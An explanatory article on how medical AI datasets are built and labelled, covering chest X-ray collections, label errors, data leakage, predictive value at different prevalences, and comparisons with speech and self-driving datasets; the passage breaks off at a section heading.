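# Data quality and data collection in medical AI: radiology images, COVID-19 cough detectors and insurance claims

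## How medical data become a clinical model

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray, a recorded cough or a history of insurance claims, and returns a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Most current systems learn to do this from past cases instead of following diagnostic rules written by hand. Developers give a learning program many past cases, each paired with an answer called a *label*, such as "pneumonia" or "COVID-19 positive". The program then adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. How well the model performs on a new patient depends heavily on which people the past cases came from and how each case was labeled.

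Hospitals keep records to treat patients and get paid, rarely with machine learning in mind. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that the resulting data reflect clinical workflows, particular devices and local coding habits. According to the review, a bigger dataset is not necessarily better, because it can preserve systematic faults that more powerful models may exploit more efficiently.

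### From a patient in Boston to a dataset

MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a widely used public collection of chest X-rays, illustrates the usual route from medical data to a clinical model. Suppose a man arrives short of breath at the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in 2014. A doctor suspects pneumonia or heart failure and orders a chest X-ray. A radiologist reads the image and writes a short report for that doctor. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe what happened to such images afterwards in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a Large Publicly Available Database of Labeled Chest Radiographs*. The team searched the hospital's archive for every study of patients admitted to the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, and obtained 377,110 images from 227,827 examinations.

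The collection includes only people whom a doctor had a reason to examine. People who stayed at home with a cough are absent, and only a third of the examinations are labeled "No Finding".

The images also contain text written by the X-ray machines, such as the patient's orientation and the time. The team's software blacked out dates and patient identifiers but deliberately kept text useful to a radiologist. When reviewers checked 6,900 images by hand, some still showed the name of a ward, such as "MICU" (the medical intensive care unit). A radiologist would find this unremarkable, but a learning program can use it as a strong hint that the patient is very ill.

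Two programs labelled the images by searching the radiologists' written reports for mentions of 14 categories, most of them abnormalities, and classing each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. No radiologist read the images again to label them. These *report-derived labels* omit whatever the radiologist left out of the report and reflect any uncertainty in it. For pneumonia, the uncertain labels (17,789) outnumber the positive ones (15,769).

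A label can differ from the truth about a patient. The best available way of establishing that truth is called the *reference standard*. For a lump in the lung it might be a biopsy; for COVID-19 it is usually a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. Where nobody ordered such a test, dataset makers often use expert readings instead, and experts disagree. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025), a review of medical imaging datasets, reports that experts differ little over large, mostly healthy organs and more over small structures such as lung nodules. Sometimes the label is a *proxy label*, which records something else in place of the disease, such as the cost of a person's care.

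Before training begins, developers set part of the data aside. They fit the model to the *training set*, use a *validation set* to choose between versions of it, and measure the final version's performance on the *test set*. Johnson and colleagues divided their collection by patient, with 64,586 people in the training set, 500 in the validation set and 293 in the test set. They picked the test cases to cover all the abnormalities, so 89.1% of test examinations have a finding, compared with 76.5% in the training set.

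Dividing by patient guards against *data leakage*, in which information from the test cases reaches the model during training. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes leakage as a long-recognised and leading cause of errors in machine learning. If one X-ray of a man is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model can score well by matching his ribs and pacemaker while learning little about pneumonia. A 2026 study of brain scans, *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, lists other sources of leakage: exact copies, resized or recompressed copies, neighbouring slices of one scan, and processing steps that developers tune on the whole dataset before dividing it. Software can find copied images, but finding two different images of one patient requires identifiers, which some public collections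 do not release.

Splitting images at random instead of by patient can raise a model's scores substantially. According to *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, papers that split images at random usually report accuracy above 95%, while papers that test on new patients report between 60% and 90%. These papers cover different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of random splitting, but the problem is common. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of software that measures bone loss around teeth, found that only four of sixteen publications confirmed a split by patient.

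### What the scores measure, and in whom

A diagnostic model usually returns a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people who test negative. Lowering the threshold catches more ill people but also causes more false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, is the chance that the model scores a random ill person higher than a random healthy person, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

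A patient with a positive result wants to know something else, namely how likely the illness is. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) answers that question: it is the share of flagged people who are truly ill. It depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it to 10,000 people of whom 2% are ill. Among the 200 ill people it flags 180. Among the 9,800 well people it wrongly flags a tenth, or 980. So 1,160 people receive a positive result and 180 of them have the disease, which gives a PPV of about 15.5%. The same test in other populations gives very different answers:

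| Prevalence | Ill people flagged, per 10,000 tested | Well people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69.2% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

A developer who evaluates a test on equal numbers of ill and well people can truthfully report a PPV of 90%. If a screening programme used the same test at 2% prevalence, more than five in six of its alarms would be false. The AUC does not show this problem, because it compares one ill person with one well person, regardless of how many there are of each. Accuracy is even more misleading. At 2% prevalence, the test classifies about 90% of people correctly, compared with about 98% for a model that calls everyone healthy.

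The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is a simplification. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes, though it concedes that they can vary indirectly with prevalence. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) give the variation more weight in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, writing that a test developed where disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where disease is rarer. If sensitivity fell to 80% and specificity rose to 95% for the test above, its PPV at 2% prevalence would improve to about 24.6%, but it would miss 40 of the 200 ill people instead of 20. Developers cannot work out the size of such a shift from the hospital data alone, so they have to test the model on the people who will receive it.

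All of these scores also depend on the label being correct. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of software that detects inflammation at the root of a tooth, discusses labels that come only from reading the same X-ray the model receives. It cites a sensitivity of 0.27 for such a label when compared with examination of the tissue itself. A model that reproduced those labels perfectly would get a perfect score but miss nearly three quarters of the disease. The five reporting guidelines that the review compares all require researchers to describe their reference standard, but none requires them to say whether they established the label independently of the image.

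### Data left over from care and data collected on purpose

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, call it "passive" collection when researchers gather a dataset from routine care. This is fast and cheap, and it is how medical datasets grow to include tens or hundreds of thousands of patients. But routine care differs for sick and well people, and the data reflect those differences. An intensive care ward may use different equipment and settings than an outpatient clinic, so the appearance of an image can correlate with the severity of the illness.

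*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. The timing of the orders predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the 174 tests where the two were compared. A blood test at three in the morning suggests that the doctor was worried about the patient. That worry is a *confounder*, a factor linked to both the data (when the test took place) and the label (whether the patient lived), which makes an otherwise irrelevant signal look predictive.

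Cleaning the records can bias the data towards sick patients, because researchers often keep only patients with enough data to analyse, and the sickest patients have the most. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 people who had received anaesthesia. Patients in a severely ill class had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. Requiring complete records therefore removes healthy people, who are most of the people a screening test would be used on.

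A purpose-built study can avoid much of this. Its organisers can decide in advance whom to enrol and give everyone the same examination and the same reference standard. They can also hide the model's input data from the people who assign the labels, whereas a radiologist in routine care usually knows why the doctor ordered the X-ray. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, say that good data are easier to get this way but that the work can be slow and expensive.

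Such studies also leave people out. UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, and Riley and colleagues point out that testing a model on its data leaves the model's performance outside that age range uncertain. Studies that rely on volunteers can suffer from *recruitment bias*, where the way people enter the study depends on their illness or symptoms. Nearly all the studies in the dental review excluded poor-quality images, which made their cases easier than those a dentist sees.

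### Why a held-out test set repeats the fault

If ward names or scanner settings in a hospital's archive correlate with disease, a developer who sets aside a random tenth of the patients for testing will find the same correlation there. A model that relies on it will pass the test.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but isn't the disease itself. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Location and shape both predicted the label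 in the original arrangement, so testing on more pictures like those could not have shown which one the network had learned.

Ong Ly and colleagues trained a standard image model on the Boston X-rays to recognise five conditions. It reached an AUC of 0.85 on held-out Boston patients and 0.73 on X-rays from Stanford. They then trained the model again on images whose pixels they had shuffled at random, which destroys all anatomy and leaves only the overall proportions of dark and bright. The model still scored 0.63 on shuffled Boston images, but 0.50, the level of chance, on shuffled Stanford ones. The proportions of dark and bright therefore helped the model on the Boston test set but not on Stanford's. Across the study's thirteen datasets, which also include heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge notes, the average AUC fell from 0.87 on data from the original source to 0.68 on data from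 elsewhere.

I would not put the whole of that fall down to shortcuts.

Hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they label data, but a model trained at Stanford scored only 0.02 lower in Boston (0.77, down from 0.79). Ong Ly and colleagues propose estimating a model's score on outside data by taking its score on data from its original source and subtracting the amount by which the shuffled version exceeds chance. The estimates were close for several datasets but far too low for others. For heart tracings, the estimate was 0.52, while the model scored 0.70 on outside data.

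Pooling images from several hospitals did not solve the problem. A model trained on the Boston images and a third collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, scored 0.85 on held-out patients from those two sources and 0.69 at Stanford, slightly below the model trained on Boston alone. The team suspects that such a model first identifies the source of an image and then applies the shortcuts that work for that source. Identifying the source is feasible. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) used public chest X-rays to repeat "Name That Dataset!", an older computer-vision exercise in which a model has to identify the collection an image came from. It found bias even in large and carefully curated collections.

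Statisticians distinguish *internal validation*, which uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, from *external validation*, which uses data from a different source. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to calling the two parts of a random split "independent", since both come from one dataset even if no patient appears in both. Internal validation can expose *overfitting*, where a model has fitted quirks of individual training cases that do not recur in other cases, but it cannot expose a model's reliance on quirks that recur throughout the source.

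External validation can expose shortcuts if the second source does not share them. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same shortcuts may work in both places, in which case a good external score proves little. Two sources can also share labelling errors. One of the two programs that labelled the Boston X-rays came from the Stanford project, and both used that project's list of search terms. If that software misreads a common phrase in radiology reports, it can make the same mistake at both hospitals, and a model that has learned the error will be marked correct at either one.

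## A medical voice dataset compared with speech and self-driving corpora

Bridge2AI-Voice, a North American collection of voice recordings linked to medical information, shows roughly what a purpose-built medical dataset costs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for it in the hope that software could learn to recognise illnesses of the throat, brain, lungs and mood from how people sound. Developers of speech recognition and self-driving cars have far more data to work with, and too little spending on medical data explains only part of the difference.

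### What the NIH grant bought

In *Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026), investigators at five sites in the United States and Canada screened patients before their specialty clinic appointments to find adults with voice, neurological, mood or respiratory disorders. A separate dataset covers children. Patients who consented answered questionnaires, including one on known confounders such as smoking. They also recorded a standard series of tasks, including coughing, holding a vowel and reading a set passage, on a tablet, with a headset where possible. The dataset also has a field for a clinician-confirmed diagnosis, which is a much more reliable label than one derived from a report.

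PhysioNet's *New Dataset* (2025) announced the first version, which had 12,523 recordings from 306 people. Version 4.0, released in 2026, has 48,226 recordings from 1,370 people, 263 of them controls, totaling 189.7 hours. A new automated review checked every recording for sound quality, whether the person had done the task, and speech that might identify someone. As a result, the team withdrew 5,752 recordings it had already published, more than a sixth of the previous version.

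The University of South Florida's *Landmark AI project led by USF Health harnesses voice to diagnose disease* reports a grant of $14 million over four years and a goal of 10,000 voices. The grant works out to about $10,200 for each of the 1,370 participants, or about $73,800 per hour of recordings. Both figures overstate the cost of recording one more patient, because the grant also paid for common recording standards, ethics work, software tools and the children's dataset. Still, the original plan worked out to $1,400 a voice, about a seventh of the present average.

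The number of recordings makes the dataset look larger than it is, because each person contributed about 35 on average. A developer learns much less from 35 recordings of one man with Parkinson's disease than from one recording each of 35 patients. The dataset has separate tables for 20 conditions. If each of the 1,107 patients had only one of them, there would be about 55 patients per condition on average, and a developer who held out a fifth for testing would have 11 test patients. If the model recognised nine of those 11, its measured sensitivity would be 82%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 98%, too wide to distinguish a useless test from an excellent one.

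Privacy limits what outsiders can do with the data. Users who obtain credentials and sign an agreement receive measurements computed from the sound, but not the sound files themselves. These measurements include spectrograms, which chart the strength of each frequency over time. The team removed every second time frame from them to make speakers harder to identify. Where people spoke freely, it also withheld anything that would reveal their words. Researchers can apply for the raw audio, but their institution must approve the request. Without that audio, a researcher who suspects that a model relies on background noise cannot check by listening to the recordings.

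If one clinic supplied most of the patients with Parkinson's disease, a model could learn to recognize the acoustics of that clinic's consulting room instead of the disease. The dataset gives each site a pseudonym, so developers can at least check for this by training on four sites and testing on the fifth.

### How speech researchers obtained their data

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built its speech research around shared data. Doddington, in *CSR Corpus Development*, writes that common speech collections and evaluation had "major emphasis from the very beginning" of the programme. From 1987, the agency set most of its speech and language research as well-defined tasks with formal, quantitative scoring. According to an AAAS (2011) conference abstract, this began as a guard against fraud but also sped up communication between researchers and made it easier for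 newcomers to join. The US standards agency, NIST, supplied the test protocols and reference test sets, as *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* describes.

Papyan, Donoho and Donoho (2024), in *Comment on "Health Data Platforms"*, call this method the common task framework. It needs a public dataset, a defined task, an agreed measure of performance and researchers who compete to improve their scores. They write that in DARPA's annual contests in biometrics, such as face recognition, models usually approached or exceeded human performance after five to ten years, whatever the underlying technology. They conclude that the framework matters more than any particular algorithm. However, nearly all their examples are successes, and a fair test would also count contests that stalled.

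A shared test also becomes less useful over time. DARPA's speech researchers worked for five years on a collection called Resource Management, and the agency then replaced it with a harder one that included unlimited vocabulary, natural grammar and spontaneous speech.

Later collections grew by using speech that already came with text. LibriSpeech, a standard English collection from 2015, consists of about 1,000 hours of audiobooks read by volunteers. Software aligned the recordings with the printed text, which served as the transcript. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and whatever transcripts came with it.

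Meta's system for more than 1,600 languages combines found data with paid collection. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, first trained a model on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. They used *self-supervised learning*, in which the program hides short stretches of the audio and learns to pick out what belongs in the gap, so nobody has to supply a label. They then trained the model on transcribed speech, which the paper puts at 120,710 hours in total, although its breakdown by source adds up to 177,700. On either figure, there is only about 3% or 4% as much transcribed speech as untranscribed.

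Meta commissioned new recordings for languages with little or no recorded speech. Local organisations recruited and paid native speakers, with a target of ten hours from ten people in each language. Speakers chose from more than 1,500 prompts, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. Software screened the files, linguists inspected a sample from every language, and trained technicians examined 279 languages in depth. These recordings are the part of Meta's data that most resembles Bridge2AI-Voice. Despite Meta's wealth, they came to only 3,350 hours in 348 languages, at most 3% of its transcribed training data.

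### What driving datasets and a working fleet provide

Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, released the Waymo Open Dataset, a sample of recordings from the self-driving cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google. It has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each from San Francisco, Mountain View and Phoenix. Each car carried five cameras and five lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser pulses. Trained annotators drew about 12 million three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, and the company had the boxes reviewed. Sun and colleagues compare the dataset with nuScenes, another public driving dataset, whose cars each had six cameras and one lidar.

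| Collection | Hours | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge2AI-Voice 4.0 | 189.7 | Health information on 1,370 people |
| LibriSpeech | About 1,000 | Text of audiobooks |
| Whisper training data | 680,000 | Transcripts from the web |
| Omnilingual ASR, transcribed part | 120,710 | Transcripts in 1,690 languages |
| nuScenes | 5.5 | 1.4 million 3D boxes |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 6.4 | About 12 million 3D boxes |

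The medical collection is about 30 times as long as Waymo's, so hours alone are a poor measure of how much a developer can learn. The number of boxes overstates the size of Waymo's dataset, because annotators marked the same car again ten times a second. The 12 million boxes follow about 113,000 separate objects, which is still some 80 times the number of people in Bridge2AI-Voice. Unusual objects remain scarce. The lidar labels cover about 60,000 vehicles but only 620 cyclists.

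Sun and colleagues took their test scenes from a separate geographical area, but the same company's cars and annotators produced both the training and test data. The test would therefore not expose a fault in the sensors or labelling rules.

Larger driving datasets can rely on weaker labels. *Scalable Scene Flow from Point Clouds in the Real World* (2021) mentions a collection of more than 1,000 hours in which the car's own perception software, not a person, marked the surrounding objects. If that software fails to detect a type of vehicle, the labels omit it too.

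The public dataset covers a tiny part of what Waymo's cars encounter. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and its passengers pay for the rides that produce this experience. The company reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

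The company did this analysis itself, but it used public crash reports and listed them so that others can repeat the work. The human figure is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about three quarters. A more important limit is that the human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways.

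On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted its freeway driving in other states. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

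*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven on California highways for years before it offered public rides there, so lack of time on freeways is not an obvious explanation. The department cited similar incidents on 18 May and said that the later ones had happened despite corrective action. Road closures are a small share of driving, and their layout varies from site to site. The cars may have met too few of them, or Waymo's engineers may have corrected the May failures too narrowly. In either case, 271 million miles of mostly uneventful driving were weak evidence of how the cars would behave at a closed lane.

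### How far money explains the difference

The budget limits the size of the dataset in a project like Bridge2AI-Voice, which has released data on 1,370 adults out of a planned 10,000 people. At the average cost per person so far, adding the other 8,630 would cost about $88 million. The actual cost should be lower, because the team has already written its software and agreed on its procedures.

But medicine as a whole does have buyers for data. *The Open-Source Movement Comes to Medical Datasets* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says that expertly annotated image collections can cost millions of dollars, so large corporations fund much of the research. At least one company has paid radiologists to label a large set of chest X-rays from the images themselves. Companies do not necessarily share the data they buy, however, and academic researchers cannot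 use datasets that are kept private.

Medical labels also take more work to produce. Bensoussan and colleagues ran two speech recognisers over 43,330 of their recordings and combined the results into a transcript of about 706,000 words, with no manual typing. Those words could serve as labels for training a speech recogniser, but a developer of a medical model needs diagnoses, which a clinician has to establish one patient at a time. Software cannot easily supply them, because a program that could diagnose these patients from their voices is what the project aims to make possible.

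Experts do not always know the right answer either. Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example in a talk reported by Allegretto (2023) in *SIIM*. Radiologists' standard grading of knee X-rays accounted for 9% of the disparity in pain between Black and white patients with knee trouble, while an algorithm that learned from patients' own reports of pain accounted for 43%. The improvement came from using the patients' reports, whereas a bigger budget for radiologists would have produced more of the less informative label.

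Protecting privacy adds delay as well as expense. Papyan and colleagues point to the costs of complying with US and European privacy law, and Obermeyer said that obtaining heart tracings for one study took several years because of regulation and the difficulty of extracting the data. Meta could reduce its privacy problem by asking speakers not to mention personal details. Medical researchers can remove a patient's name and address, but they need to keep information about the illness, which is often the most sensitive part of the record.

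Purpose-built data collection is very expensive for rare illnesses. If one person in a thousand has a disease, a study must enrol about 100,000 people to find 100 cases. At $10,200 a person, that would cost about a billion dollars. Bridge2AI-Voice avoids this problem by recruiting at specialty clinics, where cases are common. However, this makes it uncertain how a model would perform on the general public, who have milder illness and different reasons for being hoarse. Serious car crashes are also rare. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. The company could measure such a small rate only because its cars were already driving that distance commercially.

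Developers of medical models also learn of their mistakes more slowly, if at all. A Waymo car's sensors register a collision, federal rules oblige the company to report it, and in November a state regulator acted within a week of the freeway incidents. A patient whom a model wrongly clears may go home, become ill a year later and visit another hospital. Unless somebody connects the two records, the developer will keep counting that patient as healthy. Obermeyer said of medical algorithms that "we don't know how these things are performing in the real world", because researchers cannot get the data. Linking records costs money and requires hospitals and insurers to agree to share them, and some outcomes take years to appear however much a developer spends.

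### When errors in labels average out

Speech recognition models trained on web transcripts work well even though the transcripts contain misspellings, omissions and badly timed captions. This is a good argument against paying so much for labels. If quantity can make up for poor labels in speech, medical developers might also do better to collect millions of rough labels than thousands of careful ones, depending on the kind of error in the labels.

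Suppose that a patient with certain features has a true probability *p* of being ill, and that each label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, whoever the patient is. The probability that the label reads "ill" is then:

*q* = (1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × (1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *p*

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, *q* rises whenever *p* rises, so a model that learns *q* will still rank patients in the right order. With 20% of labels wrong, a patient with a true risk of 10% appears to have a risk of 26%, and one with a true risk of 60% appears to have a risk of 56%. The gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to 30. The number of examples needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as much data, which speech companies can usually get.

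Errors that depend on the patient behave differently. Imagine two hospitals where 20% of patients have pneumonia. The first records every case, while the second misses half of them, so its labels show 10%. A model that can recognise the hospital from the image will learn that patients at the second one have half the risk. Adding a million more patients from both hospitals will only make it more certain of this. Statisticians write the expected squared error of such an estimate as

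*b*² + *s*² ÷ *n*

where *b* is the systematic error, *s* measures the random variation and *n* is the number of examples. A larger *n* shrinks the second term and leaves *b* untouched.

Some labeling errors can matter for one use of a model but not another. If labels missed 30% of cases at every hospital and in every type of patient, a model would rank patients correctly but underestimate everyone's risk by 30%. That might be acceptable for deciding which X-ray a radiologist should read first, but not for telling a patient how likely the disease is.

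Speech data also contain systematic errors. Many transcripts on the web come from older speech recognisers, which repeat the same mistakes. OpenAI's team wrote rules to detect and discard these transcripts before training Whisper. Keren and colleagues had a second supplier check samples from 206 languages and found recordings filed under the wrong language code in 20 of those languages. A wrong code can affect a whole batch, and more recordings from the same supplier would have repeated the error. Labels derived from radiology reports can also repeat an error across many images.

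Even random label errors in a test set distort a model's measured performance, especially when the disease is rare, and adding more data with the same error rate does not correct this. If 200 of 10,000 people are ill and 1% of the labels are wrong at random, 2 of the ill people will be labelled "well" and 98 of the 9,800 healthy people will be labelled "ill". A perfect model would flag the 200 people who are really ill, but only 198 of the 296 people labelled "ill", so its measured sensitivity would be 67%. A test set a hundred times larger would produce a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure.

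A developer with a lot of rough training data still needs a smaller test set with careful labels. Speech researchers have had such test sets since the 1980s, but many medical tasks still lack one. In its announcement of Bridge2AI-Voice, the University of South Florida suggests that start-ups that developed voice tests on private data could check them on recordings of the dataset's patients.

### Attempts to share medical data

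To widen access to medical images, Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging was offering nine annotated datasets, with more than a million images, for free download by August 2021. It had also joined Microsoft to build a platform for images from institutions around the world. Matthew Lungren, then the center's co-director, told Stanford HAI that if companies collect data and don't share them, "they will be the only ones who can innovate". But many of the images came from Stanford's own medical centre. Free access lets thousands of researchers study those patients, but it doesn't make the patient group more varied, and everyone who downloads the datasets also gets any errors in the labels.

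Nightingale Open Science, a nonprofit platform that Obermeyer co-founded in 2019, labels medical images and similar data with what later happened to the patient, so that a model can learn from outcomes rather than doctors' opinions. In June 2023 Obermeyer said that about 600 people from 40 countries had used it over the previous year, most of whom had no data of their own. Obermeyer also acknowledged that outcome data are hard to obtain for diverse populations.

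Papyan and colleagues welcomed Nightingale as a way to bring the common task framework into medicine, but they thought it lacked an essential part, a substantial reward for winners. DARPA gave its winners generous research awards, and Netflix paid $1 million to the team that won its contest. Papyan and colleagues proposed prizes for donating data and designing contests as well as for winning them. They also noted that all of Nightingale's datasets were labelled, and urged it to add unlabelled ones. Self-supervised learning on unlabelled data already works as a first stage of training for medical images, as it does for speech. It would reduce the number of expert labels that developers need for training, though they would still need labels for testing.

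They also wanted Nightingale to collect reports from hospitals that use the resulting models. Obermeyer's other venture, Dandelion Health, addresses the same gap by testing finished algorithms. A developer uploads an algorithm to a protected system, where Dandelion runs it on separate patient data and reports how well it performs, with attention to race, sex and geography. The developer gets external validation without receiving the patient records. The results may not hold at a hospital that buys the algorithm if its patients differ from Dandelion's.

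## The ChestX-ray14 dataset and labels taken from radiology reports

In 2017 the NIH's research hospital released ChestX-ray14, a free collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Dozens of teams have published results on it, and developers of COVID-19 detectors later used it for COVID-negative images. Software produced the labels by searching radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. Many of those labels do not match the images. A model trained on them was much better at recognising a collapsed lung in patients who had already received treatment than in patients who still needed it.

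### How software turned reports into labels

For *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) chose eight common conditions and searched the hospital's archive, which covered 1992 to 2015, for reports that mentioned them. Two programs matched the words in each report to entries in standard medical vocabularies, so that different names for a condition led to the same label. Some of these groupings were loose. "Effusion", for example, covered fluid around the heart as well as the lungs. Later in 2017 the team added six more conditions, including emphysema, and the dataset reached its present size.

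Radiologists often name a disease to rule it out. In the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple search for "clear of" followed by a disease would rule out only the first condition. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote rules that used the grammar of the sentence to apply "clear of" to all three. Other rules removed uncertain mentions, such as "cannot exclude" or "may represent", so an X-ray could have no pneumonia label even if pneumonia was listed as possible in its report. In the final version, 60,412 images, just over half, are labelled with none of the 14 conditions.

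To check the software, the team compared its output with human annotations of 2,435 reports from another collection. The overall positive predictive value (PPV) was 90%, but it varied by condition, from 66% for pneumonia to 100% for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). After adding the six conditions, the team had two people annotate 900 of the hospital's own reports, and the PPV on these was 94%. Some errors remained, such as an image labeled "Infiltration" whose report, shown in the paper's appendix, describes the lungs as "clear without infiltrate or effusion".

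Both checks measured how accurately the software extracted labels from the reports. A radiologist marked the location of disease on 983 images, but the team used those marks to test whether a model could locate the disease. They did not publish how often the labels matched the images.

### What a radiologist saw in the images

That figure comes from *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019). Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, first looked through about 100 images per class to learn what the labels seemed to mean. He then took a new random sample of 50 per class and checked only whether the labelled condition was visible in each image.

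Oakden-Rayner judged the labels under two rules. The permissive rule accepted any label that could plausibly fit the image, so a vague shadow at the base of the lung could count as fluid or consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), but not as a tumour. The other rule was closer to what a radiologist would report in practice.

| Label | PPV, permissive rule | PPV, clinical rule | PPV against report text, Wang and colleagues |
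|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | None at first, later 100% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The emphysema label did worst because the word has two meanings. Doctors usually mean a lung disease, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin, often after an injury or operation. In 86% of the images with the label, the report referred to air under the skin. The later PPV of 100% suggests that the report annotators also accepted the word in either sense.

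Fifty images give only a rough estimate. For cardiomegaly, the 95% confidence interval under the permissive rule is about 56% to 81%, well below the published 100%. For pneumonia it is about 46% to 72%, which includes the published 66%, so the sample is too small to show that those labels were worse than the NIH team had reported. Oakden-Rayner also checked only images that had a given label, so the PPVs don't account for missed cases. While browsing the images, Oakden-Rayner found many hernias that the software had missed.

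There was also only one reader, and radiologists disagree with each other. The reader did not know whether a patient had a fever, which can decide whether a doctor calls a shadow pneumonia. The public images were also coarser than the originals, because the NIH had reduced several thousand shades of grey to about 255, and the heart often appeared as solid white, hiding any disease behind it. Some mismatches may therefore not have been errors in the report. These limitations are weaker reasons to trust the labels for training, because a model receives the same coarse image, also without information about fever.

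Later readings by other experts also differed from the labels. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Damgaard, Eriksen and colleagues (2023) compared the labels with three sets that experts had assigned by looking at the images. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was moderate at best, and there was little or none for pneumonia and emphysema.

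Labels taken from reports may not match the X-rays because radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question. If that doctor already knows about a patient's enlarged heart, the radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray. The radiologist may also leave out a minor abnormality that doesn't affect the patient's treatment.

The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. The 43% of patients with more than one X-ray account for 84% of the images, and 18 patients have more than 100 images each. Many of these are probably daily X-rays from intensive care, where little changes from one day to the next.

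A model trained on poor labels can still do well on some tasks. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* tested a model trained on ChestX-ray14 against the majority opinion of three specialists. The model did significantly worse than practising radiologists on cardiomegaly, emphysema and hernia, but as well as they did on pneumonia. The developers had used a relabelling procedure that added positive labels for every condition, so the test does not isolate the effect of the original labels. The three conditions on which the model did worse were also rare in the training set, which may explain some of the gap.

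### Labels that radiologists assigned directly

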